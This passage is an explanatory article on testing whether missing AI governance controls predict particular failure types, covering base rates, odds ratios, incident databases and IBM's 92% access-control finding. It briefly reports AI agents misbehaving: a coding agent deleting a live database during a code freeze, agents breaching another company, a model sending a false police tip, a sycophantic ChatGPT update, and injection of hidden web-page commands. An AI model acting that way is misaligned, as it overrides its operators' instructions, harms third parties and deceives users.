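# Testing claims that missing AI controls predict specific failure types

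## What it means to say that a missing control predicts a failure

AI governance is the body of law, standards and company practice that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of it consists of lists of controls. A control is a measure an organisation takes to prevent, detect or limit a failure, such as a test before release, a limit on the data a system can reach, or a person who reviews its decisions. Consultants, regulators and researchers often also say which failure follows when a given control is missing. For example, they may expect a data leak if there is no access limit, or discriminatory decisions if there is no bias test. These are failure types, categories of harmful outcome that one can define without mentioning the control that should prevent them. A control-failure mapping is a table or statement that pairs each control with the failure expected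 in its absence.

A control is missing if the organisation did not have it in place when the failure happened. A policy that existed only on paper does not count as missing, and neither does a review that took place but overlooked the problem. If a news story does not mention a review, it is unclear whether one took place, because the reporter may not have asked.

### The two main lists of controls

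Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, names three texts as central to AI governance for organisations working across borders. One, the European Union's AI Act, is law. The other two are voluntary, and they are where most readers will find a list of controls.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists actions for managing AI risk in its *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework. The list has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Govern covers organisation-wide policies, lines of responsibility and training. Under Govern 1.6, for example, the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems. Under Map, the organisation sets out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, and Map 3.5 has it define and document how people will oversee the system. Measure covers testing and tracking, including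 monitoring the system in production (Measure 2.4) and examining its privacy risk (Measure 2.10). Under Manage, the organisation decides which risks to treat and with what resources, and Manage 2.4 calls for a way to override or switch off a system that departs from its intended use. NIST says the actions are not a checklist and that some organisations may choose only some of them, so an organisation can follow the framework in good faith and still lack any given item.

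ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against the standard. According to Dhiman, its Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives. Control A.5.2 is a process for assessing a system's impact on people and society. A.6.2.6 covers operation and monitoring; in Aviso Consultancy's wording, the minimum is monitoring the system and its performance, plus repairs, updates and support. A.6.2.8 covers recording event logs.

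Neither text has a successor yet. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says version 1.0 came out on 26 January 2023 and is under revision. According to a notice in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), this is partly because the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Entries such as Govern 3, on workforce diversity, may therefore be removed. ISO (2023) lists the first edition of the other standard, from December 2023, as the published one. European standards bodies adopted the same text in 2026, according to the Slovenian catalogue entry, SIST's *Information technology* (2026).

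### Who ties a control to a failure

NIST makes one broad claim of this kind, that without proper controls AI systems "can amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes". This claim is about controls and bad outcomes in general. The 72 subcategories at most name an area of risk, such as privacy, bias or the infringement of someone else's intellectual property. NIST does not state in any of them that an organisation that skips the privacy examination will have more data leaks. The agency's Generative AI Profile, a companion document from 2024, comes closer. It covers twelve risk areas and tags each of its more than two hundred suggested actions with the relevant risks. These tags show what each action is for, but they do not include failure rates with or without it.

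ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) is, if anything, more careful. It defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". The contents list of the final draft puts the guidance on controls in one annex and the sources of risk, such as the level of automation or hardware faults, in another. The organisation has to match controls to risks itself, by writing a statement of applicability that justifies including or leaving out each control and shows which controls address which of the risks it has found.

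The link between missing controls and particular failures comes mostly from other sources. ISMS.online, a company that sells compliance software, warns on its page about control A.5.2 of bias lawsuits, uncalibrated scores and unexpected system behaviour. This is sales copy, and it links several failures to one control. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, takes a more sober approach. Its framework for examiners (OCC, 2026) sets out sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit, and a summary table gives an illustrative risk for each.

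The largest example by far is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a repository of 2,206 mitigations extracted from 47 frameworks published between 2018 and 2026, about half of them in 2025. To find the frameworks, *AI Risk Mitigations* screened over 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for more. The mitigations include controls and wider measures such as public policy. The paper labels each one by who carries it out, at what stage, and which risk it addresses. It used a language model to help with the labelling and checked the model's work against human reviewers. Readers can filter the repository by risk to see what people have proposed against it, so it amounts to a large control-failure mapping.

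The labels are evidence of what the proposers intended. If forty frameworks recommend human review against discriminatory decisions, their agreement is evidence that the pairing is widely endorsed, but it includes no observations of whether review prevents such decisions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative states that its repository covers how the literature proposes mitigations, and leaves out which ones organisations use and how well they work.

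A certificate does not fill the gap. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), certification to ISO/IEC 42001 attests that an organisation has a documented, audited process for dealing with AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. Whether certified organisations have fewer failures is a separate empirical question, which researchers have studied for workplace injuries. In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) tried to grade what lies behind a finding of conformity. They invented a company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles and scored its audit record. Of the items, 89.9% conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of the conforming items reached the category the researchers call high assurance. The data are synthetic, so the figures are not evidence about real companies, but they illustrate how an auditor can find a control present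 even though it is weak. When the researchers applied the method to a real robotaxi accident, they marked a practice "not assessed" if the evidence did not establish it, and they warn that this label does not mean the company lacked evidence of its own.

### The bow-tie diagram

Most mappings rely, openly or not, on the bow-tie diagram from safety engineering. Shell is usually credited with bringing the diagram into everyday industrial use in the years after the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The knot in the middle is the event to be avoided, typically a loss of control over something dangerous, such as gas escaping from a pipe. On the left are the threats, the separate ways the event could come about, each with a line running to the knot. On the right, lines run from the knot to the consequences, such as a fire, a poisoned crew or a polluted sea. Barriers sit across the lines. Those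 on the left stop a threat from causing the event, and those on the right limit the damage if it happens.

The same drawing works for software. Suppose a customer-service chatbot can read customer records, and the event is that it shows one customer's record to someone else. One threat is an attacker who types instructions to make the chatbot fetch another person's file. Two barriers lie on the line between that threat and the event. An access limit confines the chatbot to the logged-in customer's record, and a filter screens its answers. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, the access limit stops 90% of them, and the filter stops 80% of those that reach it. That leaves two leaks a year (100 × 0.1 × 0.2). Without the access limit there would be 20, ten times as many.

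Another threat could be a software fault that swaps two customers' sessions and leaks 18 records a year, whether or not the access limit is in place. With this fault included, removing the limit raises the total from 20 leaked records a year to 38, which is not quite double. The number of customers who get wrong advice about refunds does not change, because the access limit is not on the causal path to that failure.

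The arithmetic assumes that barriers work independently, which real ones often don't, but it still gives some idea of what a mapping should predict. One missing barrier won't necessarily lead to a failure, because the others on the line may hold. Any effect should appear more in one failure type than in others, and other threats that lead to the same event will dilute it.

The barrier picture suits some controls better than others. An access limit blocks a path to failure, whereas an inventory of AI systems blocks none and presumably helps by letting someone notice that a barrier has gone. The impact assessment also fits poorly. NIST's crosswalk, a table that matches its own entries with the clauses and controls of ISO/IEC 42001, pairs the impact assessment process with at least eleven entries, including ones on safety culture, security and privacy. It would be surprising if omitting something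 so general led to one particular failure type. Dhiman objects that crosswalks flatten differences in what each text governs and how it conceives of risk. A simpler problem for testing a mapping from missing controls to failures is that a crosswalk only matches controls with other controls.

Controls with the same name can also act at different points in a process. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, reviewed 24 sources on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through software tools, and concluded that governance frameworks define obligations without specifying where an approval threshold applies or how to block an unsafe action. Two companies can both report "human oversight" when a clerk approves every payment at one and a manager reads a monthly summary at the other. A study that codes both as having the control treats two different controls as the same.

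### Prevention and specificity

A mapping such as "no access limit, therefore a data leak" contains two claims, and one can be true when the other is false. The prevention claim is that systems without the control fail more often than systems with it. The specificity claim is that the missing control raises the rate of one failure type more than the rates of others.

A finding that systems without the control fail no more often than systems with it would refute the prevention claim. Researchers cannot establish this from failures alone. They also need a comparison group of systems or organisations that did not have the failure, and they need to know how many of those also lacked the control.

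The specificity claim fails if the missing control is associated with an equal rise in every failure type, or with a larger rise in a type the mapping did not name. Suppose companies without access limits have twice as many data leaks, discriminatory decisions and wrong answers to customers as other companies. This result is consistent with the prevention claim but not the specificity claim, and the most likely explanation is that these companies are careless about most things, including access limits.

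The test is informative only if both claims could turn out to be false. If a researcher defines the failure type as "unauthorised access due to absent access controls", every case will lack access controls by definition.

### One table, worked

Suppose that, of 1,000 AI systems, 800 lack some control and 200 have it. Over a year, 50 systems fail, and 40 of those lacked the control. A headline writer could report that 80% of failures happened where the control was missing.

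| | Failed | Did not fail | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control missing | 40 | 760 | 800 | 5% |
| Control in place | 10 | 190 | 200 | 5% |
| All systems | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

The headline is accurate, but the control makes no difference. Systems fail at the same 5% rate without it (40 of 800) and with it (10 of 200). Four fifths of the failed systems lacked the control because four fifths of all systems lacked it. The proportion of all systems, failed or not, that lack the control is called the base rate, and here it is 800 of 1,000.

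The relative risk and the odds ratio each summarize the comparison in one number. The relative risk is the failure rate without the control divided by the failure rate with it, here 5% ÷ 5% = 1. The odds ratio is the odds that the control was missing among failed systems divided by the same odds among systems that did not fail. Those odds are 40 to 10, or 4, for failed systems and 760 to 190, also 4, for the others, so the odds ratio is 1, which means no association.

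Keep the 50 failures exactly as they are, 40 without the control and 10 with it, and change only the base rate.

| Share of all systems lacking the control | Failure rate without it | Failure rate with it | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.3% | 1.4% | 9.3 | 10.6 |
| 80% | 5% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 4.2% | 20% | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The same 80% could appear whether the control is associated with a ninefold drop in failures, is useless, or seems to do harm. We can't tell which from the 50 failures alone.

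The relative risk is easier to understand, but the odds ratio can be estimated without surveying all 1,000 systems, which is expensive. A researcher can take the 50 that failed and draw 50 at random from those that did not. About 40 of the second group will also lack the control, so the odds ratio comes out at 1, as it should. The relative risk can't be calculated from such a sample, because the researcher chose to make failed systems half of it. When failures are rare, the two ratios are close.

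However, an odds ratio of 1 from this table would not refute the prevention claim. With only 50 failures, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 0.5 to 2. Even if the control's absence doubled the odds of failure, chance could just about produce these figures. Refuting the claim requires a ratio near 1 and an interval narrow enough to exclude any effect large enough to matter.

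Testing specificity also requires splitting the failures by type. Suppose 20 of the 50 failures were data leaks and 30 were something else, and the control was missing in 18 of the leaks and 22 of the others. The odds of a missing control are 18 to 2 among the leaks, or 9, and 22 to 8 among the other failures, or 2.75. The odds ratio between the two failure types is about 3.3. The specificity claim therefore looks right, although the control makes no difference to the overall failure rate. Across the full 1,000 systems, leaks are less common with the control than without it (1% versus 2.25%), but other failures are more common (4% versus 2.75%). A real control could reduce one type of failure and increase another. For example, a human review step might catch bad decisions but also put private files in front of more people.

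The calculation of 3.3 used only failed systems and no base rate. Incident databases, the public collections of reported AI failures, contain only failures, so a comparison between failure types is often the most that anyone can get from them. But 3.3 is a ratio between two effects, so it does not show whether the missing control raises leaks, lowers other failures, or does both. In this example it is also very imprecise, with an interval from about 0.6 to 17, because only two leaks occurred with the control in place.

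### Prediction and causation

If a study with good data finds that systems without a control fail more often, the missing control predicts failure, but it may not cause any of the failures.

Suppose there are 500 systems from careful companies, of which 2% fail, and 500 from hurried companies, of which 10% fail. The control doesn't affect the failure rate in either group, but 400 of the careful companies' systems have it and only 100 of the hurried companies' systems do. Across both groups, 42 of the 500 systems without the control fail (8.4%), compared with 18 of the 500 with it (3.6%). The relative risk for a missing control is therefore 2.3, even though installing the control everywhere would prevent no failures.

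A regulator with ten inspectors and a thousand companies can use a missing control to decide which companies to inspect, whatever causes the failures. An executive deciding whether to pay for the control needs to know whether its absence causes failures. The evidence for that has to come from cases where companies adopted the control for reasons unrelated to how careful they were, such as a legal deadline or a random draw. If their failure rates then don't fall relative to those of companies the change did not reach, that is evidence against the causal claim, even though the missing control did predict failures.

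Bias can also make controls look less effective than they are. Companies tend to put the most controls on their riskiest systems, which makes the controls look useless or even harmful. Some controls also change which failures get recorded. A company that monitors its systems will find failures that a company without monitoring would miss, so good monitoring can appear in the data as a higher failure rate.

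## What AI incident databases record and leave out

Anyone testing a control-failure mapping against real AI failures will probably start with a public incident database, because companies rarely publish their own failure records. These databases are good records of what happened and who was harmed, but they contain much less information about which controls the organisation had in place before the incident.

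### How an entry gets in

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is an archive of news stories, court papers and other public documents about harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a document, and if it concerns an event already in the database, an editor adds it to the existing entry. A new entry needs a specific event, a harm that happened or nearly happened, and an AI system that helped bring it about. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the same harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. Editors do not rule on whether every claim in a story is true, so an entry is a documented allegation.

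Under one of their rules, a near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot behaves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, the event qualifies. If a built-in safeguard detects the abnormal movement and shuts the robot down, the event usually doesn't qualify. This rule is sensible for a catalogue of harm, but it excludes many of the cases in which a control worked. Suppose 100 robots malfunction, of which 50 have an automatic shutdown that works nine times in ten and 50 have none. The database could then receive 5 cases from robots with the shutdown and 50 from robots without it, and would omit the 45 robots that stopped themselves.

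Among the other general collections, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor clusters news stories in near real time and includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on human curators and accepts controversies as well as incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels AIID entries by cause, area of risk and severity, and adds no incidents of its own.

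The newest collection covers only AI agents. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) required each record to have a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates, which came to 487 records after they merged 115 duplicates. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve support for them. Researchers' demonstrations and vulnerabilities disclosed to vendors make up 285 of the 487 records, so many are not failures in the everyday sense. Only five of those 285 had a real consequence for anyone.

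The sizes of these databases are hard to establish. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, counted 1,597 AIID entries in a dated copy of the database. For the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, the best recent figures are the numbers of entries that Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) imported for a study of responses to incidents, *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. They imported only 1,200 entries from AIID, fewer than the 1,597 in the other count, so their figures for the OECD monitor and AIAAIC are probably low as well.

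| Database | What counts as an entry | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI played a part | 1,597 on 27 July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | 7,027 imported by Popchanovska and colleagues |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | 1,478 imported by Popchanovska and colleagues |
| MIT tracker | AIID entries with new labels | No incidents of its own |
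| Agent Incident Registry | Agent failures, attacks, vulnerabilities and demonstrations | 487 on 5 September 2026 |

Adding the rows together would be a mistake, since the same event can sit in several databases.

### One entry, field by field

In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added Incident 1695, about an AI medical scribe, a program that listens to an appointment and writes the notes. According to the Australian broadcaster ABC, the scribe made up a claim that a urology patient was taking illegal drugs. An editor who creates such an entry fills in the following fields.

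| Field | What the editor enters | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The system and the harm, cautiously worded | The failure |
| Date | When the event happened or the harm began | The failure |
| Description | About 500 characters on the event, the AI's role, the harm and any immediate response | The failure and its aftermath |
| Developer | Who built or supplied the system | A party |
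| Deployer | Who chose or operated it | A party |
| Harmed or nearly harmed parties | Who suffered | The failure |
| Implicated systems | The product and the general class of system | The technology |
| Editor's note (optional) | Reasons for an unusual date or record boundary | Record-keeping |

None of these fields records which controls were in place before the incident. An analyst who wants to know whether the urologist had to check the draft, or whether anyone had tested the scribe on real consultations, must read the stored article, which may not cover either. The ABC story mentions one safeguard, which is that the patient agreed to the transcription before it began. Consent protects the patient's privacy but does not prevent the scribe from recording a drug habit the patient doesn't have.

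This limits any study that codes controls from database entries, such as the one that checked 480 AI incidents against the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the GDPR.

Kumar and colleagues tried to do better with a registry that has fields for the guardrail, meaning any safeguard on the agent, and for whether the agent or an attacker got past it. In one record, from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The instructions were a control of sorts, and they failed. The agent's permissions may also have limited what it could delete, but public sources generally report such details too rarely, so Kumar and colleagues left control outcomes out of their statistics. They also warn against using the registry to estimate how well controls work.

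Among 336 records in which a generative system acted as an agent, real harm occurred in 8% of those where a person had to approve the agent's actions and in 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. This gap is not strong evidence for human approval, because the low figure mostly reflects how those cases came to light. Almost all the records with human approval come from researchers and security teams who showed that something could go wrong. Attacks observed in real use and failures without an attacker nearly always involve real harm, and the approval group contains only one of each, while the autonomous group contains 33 in total.

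### Labels for harms and causes

AIID also hosts classification schemes that outside researchers apply to its entries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) designed one for harms. Its annotators record whether a harm is tangible (observable, such as an injury or financial loss) or intangible, and whether it has occurred or may yet occur. Two annotators classify each incident independently before peer review, according to AIID's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. The harm categories could serve as failure types.

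The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme (GMF) comes closer to explaining an incident. A coder enters the system's purpose (such as face recognition), the technology behind it (such as a transformer neural network) and the technical cause of the failure (such as training data that represents some groups badly). The coder also marks each label as known or potential, which is useful when sources give little detail.

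A technical cause is different from a missing control. If a face recognition system fails because of skewed training data, the company may never have tested it for bias, may have run a test that was too small, or may have seen a bad result and released the system anyway. All three cases would get the same GMF label, although only the company that ran no test lacked the control.

Coverage is also incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of the hosted schemes to the whole of AIID. Chincholikar and Chawla needed severity ratings for 307 entries, but CSET's labels supplied only 40, and they had to rate the rest themselves. The MIT tracker's causal labels record whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Its domain labels sort events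 into seven areas of risk with 24 subdivisions. Sidhu and colleagues think several schemes can usefully coexist, since schemes for causes and schemes for harms help with different questions. Neither kind records which controls an organisation had.

### Fixes made after the failure

If the databases don't record earlier controls, researchers might try to infer them from what organisations did after an incident. Popchanovska and colleagues have assembled the largest dataset for this. They took one news article for each of 9,705 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and used a language model to extract every action that followed the incident. The model found at least one action in 6,902 articles. It then gave each of 6,893 records up to five labels from a list of 32, for a total of 23,994 assignments. Twenty-three of the labels came from an MIT list of recommended mitigations. The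 researchers added the other nine for responses they kept finding in the news, including lawsuits, compensation and outright denial. The most common label was incident investigation, assigned 2,250 times.

To check the labels, two people independently coded 300 records. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76, and the model's agreement with each of them was 0.84 and 0.88. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the most that it could exceed chance:

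κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

If chance alone would produce 80% agreement on a label, a kappa of 0.76 means that the coders agreed about 95% of the time. These figures are good for this sort of work, but agreement varied by label. For conflict of interest protections, the kappa between the two people was only 0.17. They chose the same set of labels for 81 of the 300 records. The two people and the model saw only the names of the labels, without definitions, so the kappa values show that readers understood the names alike.

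None of the 23,994 assignments is evidence of a missing control. The researchers told the model to exclude preventive measures that came before the incident, which was right for their purpose. Three of their cases show how inferring a missing control from a later fix can go wrong.

After the technology site CNET published AI-written articles with factual errors, it added warnings to them and told readers that a human editor had checked each article before publication. If that is true, an editor reviewed the articles and missed the errors. After disturbing videos appeared on YouTube Kids, YouTube said it had tightened enforcement of its guidelines, which implies that some enforcement already existed. In a third case, ChatGPT had falsely called a Norwegian man a murderer. The model labeled the record as restricting a system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of a different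 product, its news summary tool.

Companies choose fixes to suit the failure, so a study that treats each announced fix as a control that was missing beforehand will find a link between controls and failure types whether or not one exists. This is a worse problem than occasional miscoding. In a hypothetical set of 100 data leaks and 100 discriminatory decisions, half of the companies in each group had access limits beforehand, so the true odds ratio is 1. Afterwards, 80 of the companies with leaks announce new access limits, and so do 5 of those with discriminatory decisions. An analyst who codes every announcement as a missing control gets odds of 80 to 20 for leaks and 5 to 95 for discriminatory decisions, an odds ratio of 76 that comes entirely from the companies' ideas about what prevents leaks.

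The 2,803 articles in which the model found no reported response also don't show whether controls were present. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that engineering fixes and retraining mostly happen out of public view, while lawsuits and fines make the news. They counted announced actions without checking that anyone carried them out.

### What goes unreported

Chincholikar and Chawla looked for publicly known AI incidents in companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which companies have legal reasons to write carefully. They started with 1,389 AIID entries dated 2019 to 2026 and kept the 307 they could match to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and event-driven reports from the following 12 months.

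Only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%, 95% confidence interval 0.4% to 3.3%) were identifiable in the filings. Three more appeared only through a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or an investigation, for an upper figure of 7 (2.3%). For another 278, the company had written generally about the same kind of technology or harm, but the passage matched both in just 84 of those. The incidents that companies did disclose tended to have cost a lot of money or led to formal proceedings. Zillow, the property site, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its robotaxi business.

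To check whether their keyword search had missed anything, the researchers read all the relevant filings in full for 40 incidents with no disclosure, and found no further disclosures. They also stress that leaving an incident out of a filing does not mean a company broke the law. Firms only have to disclose what matters to investors, and most AI incidents are small relative to the finances of Alphabet or Meta, which together accounted for 167 of the 307 incidents.

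The study measures how much of the public record reaches investors. All 307 incidents were already public, since they were in AIID, and the study can't count failures that never became public. The 98.7% figure is therefore not the share of all AI failures that go unreported. The study does show that securities filings are a poor place to look for the details about controls that news stories omit. It also excluded 398 of the 1,389 entries because AIID named only individuals or generic actors, so an analyst could not identify a firm whose controls to look up, in filings or anywhere else.

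A survey gives a rough idea of how many incidents the databases leave out. In IBM's press release *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (14 October 2026), 80% of executives said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the research firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives for IBM, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. About 2,580 executives in these eight countries therefore reported at least one incident each in a single year, while AIID held 1,597 entries for all countries and years.

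The comparison is crude. IBM counted agent failures, data exposure, wrong decisions and security breaches, and an incident can reach a board without harming anyone. Two respondents may work for the same company. IBM also sells AI governance products, so it has an interest in reporting a large number. Even if only a tenth of those incidents met AIID's standard, the public databases would still be missing a great many, and nobody knows whether the missing incidents resemble the recorded ones. Failures that a company catches early and fixes quietly are probably the ones where its controls worked best.

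According to IBM, 40% of the organisations with such an incident changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Nordqvist notes that the others may have retrained staff or altered software instead, which is another reason not to infer from later policy changes which controls were missing.

Some failures go unreported because the company hasn't noticed them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so any incident count that stopped in August would have missed it.

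### What an investigation of an AI agent needs

A news story may establish that an agent emailed a customer's file to a stranger, but an investigator still has to find out why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a web page with hidden commands or a tool with more access than the task required. Cognitive errors are mistakes in what the agent observed, understood or decided. One incident can involve all three. In the email example, a web page may have contained hidden commands to send the file, the developer may have failed to filter such text, and the agent may have misread whose orders it was following.

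Each explanation needs its own evidence. Activity logs show the inputs, the agent's written reasoning and the actions it took. With system documentation and access to the system, an investigator can examine the instructions and try to reproduce the failure. Information about the tools shows what the agent had permission to do. Public reports seldom contain any of this, partly because it is sensitive. A log may include a user's private messages, and a company may not want to publish its agent's reasoning.

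The permissions and filters on that list are controls, so most of the records that would explain the failure would also show whether a control was missing. For organisational controls, an investigator also needs what Sidhu and colleagues call organisational context, which includes documented safeguards, oversight structures and the routes by which staff approve or escalate decisions. Even with full access, an investigator may remain uncertain about the cause. When an update made ChatGPT's underlying model excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each apparently beneficial, might have caused the problem in combination.

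### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Governments will receive some of this information under new laws. Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. Providers will have 2 days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems start in December 2027.

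California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the definition has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or injury
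- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, uses the same definition.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, discusses a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI agents. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. Under the law, a break-in at another company that injures nobody falls outside the provisions on model weights and loss of control. It would have to count as harm from a catastrophic risk, or involve both deception of the developer and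 a demonstrated increase in such risk. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI objects that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The public learned of this and similar incidents from company disclosures, outside researchers, government evaluators and the firms that the agents had broken into.

In October 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and NIST jointly issued voluntary recommendations on handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. According to Hoefer, developers who follow them would keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what an agent did, analyse root causes and share near misses as well as incidents. If companies comply, officials could see which safeguards stopped an agent and which did not. AIID's rule on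 built-in safeguards tends to exclude this information. Hoefer adds that companies may hesitate because a frank report shows what engineers knew and when, and a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it.

GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends that they require independent investigations of serious cases and specify which data developers must preserve. It suggests trialling safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly. These changes would help an analyst tell a missing control from one that failed, but they would not supply a base rate, because nobody would have to report on systems that had no incidents or near misses.

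## The finding that 92% of companies with AI breaches lacked access controls

Public incident databases rarely record which controls a company had, but researchers can ask the company. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does this every year for a data breach study that IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes. According to IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), the latest edition covers 602 organisations that had suffered a breach. Roughly one in five reported an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked "proper AI access controls". In 2025 the equivalent figures were 13% and 97%.

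IBM treats the missing control as a cause of the breaches. IBM (2025) wrote in its press release for the 2025 edition that "ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached". Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that a year later the company described incidents driven by basic gaps in enforcement as a predictable outcome of sparse access controls. But the study includes only companies that had a breach, so it can't show which companies are more likely to have one.

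### Who took part and what they answered

Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that Ponemon held 3,558 interviews for the 2026 edition, about breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. It also notes that IBM sells the identity and encryption products that the findings favour. The companies were not a random sample. In the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, IBM says that margins of error don't apply to the data, that nobody tested whether the companies that declined to take part were different, and that the sample probably leans towards companies with mature security programmes. Ponemon also recruits new companies each year, so the fall from 97% to 92% does not mean that any company improved.

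The 2025 report prints some of its questions word for word, such as "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" (shadow AI is AI that staff use without their employer's approval). It does not print the question behind the 97% or define "proper", and it describes the finding in two ways. In the executive summary, 97% of AI-related breaches involved AI systems that lacked proper access controls, whereas in the chapter on AI, 97% of the organisations said that they lacked them. A company that protected the system the attackers broke into but left another one open could fit the second description but not the first.

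Emerging Europe gives a partial definition for 2026: IBM's "proper" controls include role-based access, which limits people to what their job requires, and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. It is unclear whether a company with only one of the two would meet the standard. The headline of Joos (2026), *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, blurs the standard further by replacing "proper" with "basic", since a company can have basic controls that fall short of proper ones.

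AI breaches also include many types of failure. In 2026 the most common causes were compromised apps, plug-ins or APIs (connections that let programs exchange data) and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each, according to an IBM press release (2026). In the 2025 survey, 24% of the organisations with an AI incident reported model inversion, in which an attacker works out a model's training data from its answers. Someone with a valid login could do that, so access controls would probably stop fewer of these attacks than break-ins by outsiders. IBM did not split the 97% by type of attack, so readers can't check whether controls were missing more often in the attacks they ought to stop.

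### From 92% to an odds ratio

The 92% alone doesn't show that companies without access controls are at greater risk. Showing that would require comparing it with the base rate, the share of all companies that lack the controls.

As an approximate comparison, only 40% of all organisations in IBM's 2026 study reported using access controls on AI models and data, so 60% did not. For 2025, Security Today's *India records highest average cost of a data breach* (2025) gives a similar figure of 37% for India alone. India made up 9% of that year's sample, or about 54 companies.

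If the 92% and the 40% measured the same thing, we could calculate the rest by scaling the sample to 1,000 companies and taking "one in five" literally.

1. 200 companies had an AI breach, and 800 had only some other kind of breach.
2. Of the 200, 92% lacked access controls. That is 184 companies, which leaves 16 that had them.
3. Of all 1,000, 60% lacked access controls, which is 600 companies.
4. Subtracting the 184 from the 600 leaves 416 companies that lacked the controls and had no AI breach. They are 52% of the 800.

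| | AI breach | Other breach only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls missing | 184 | 416 | 600 |
| Access controls in place | 16 | 384 | 400 |
| Share missing | 92% | 52% | 60% |

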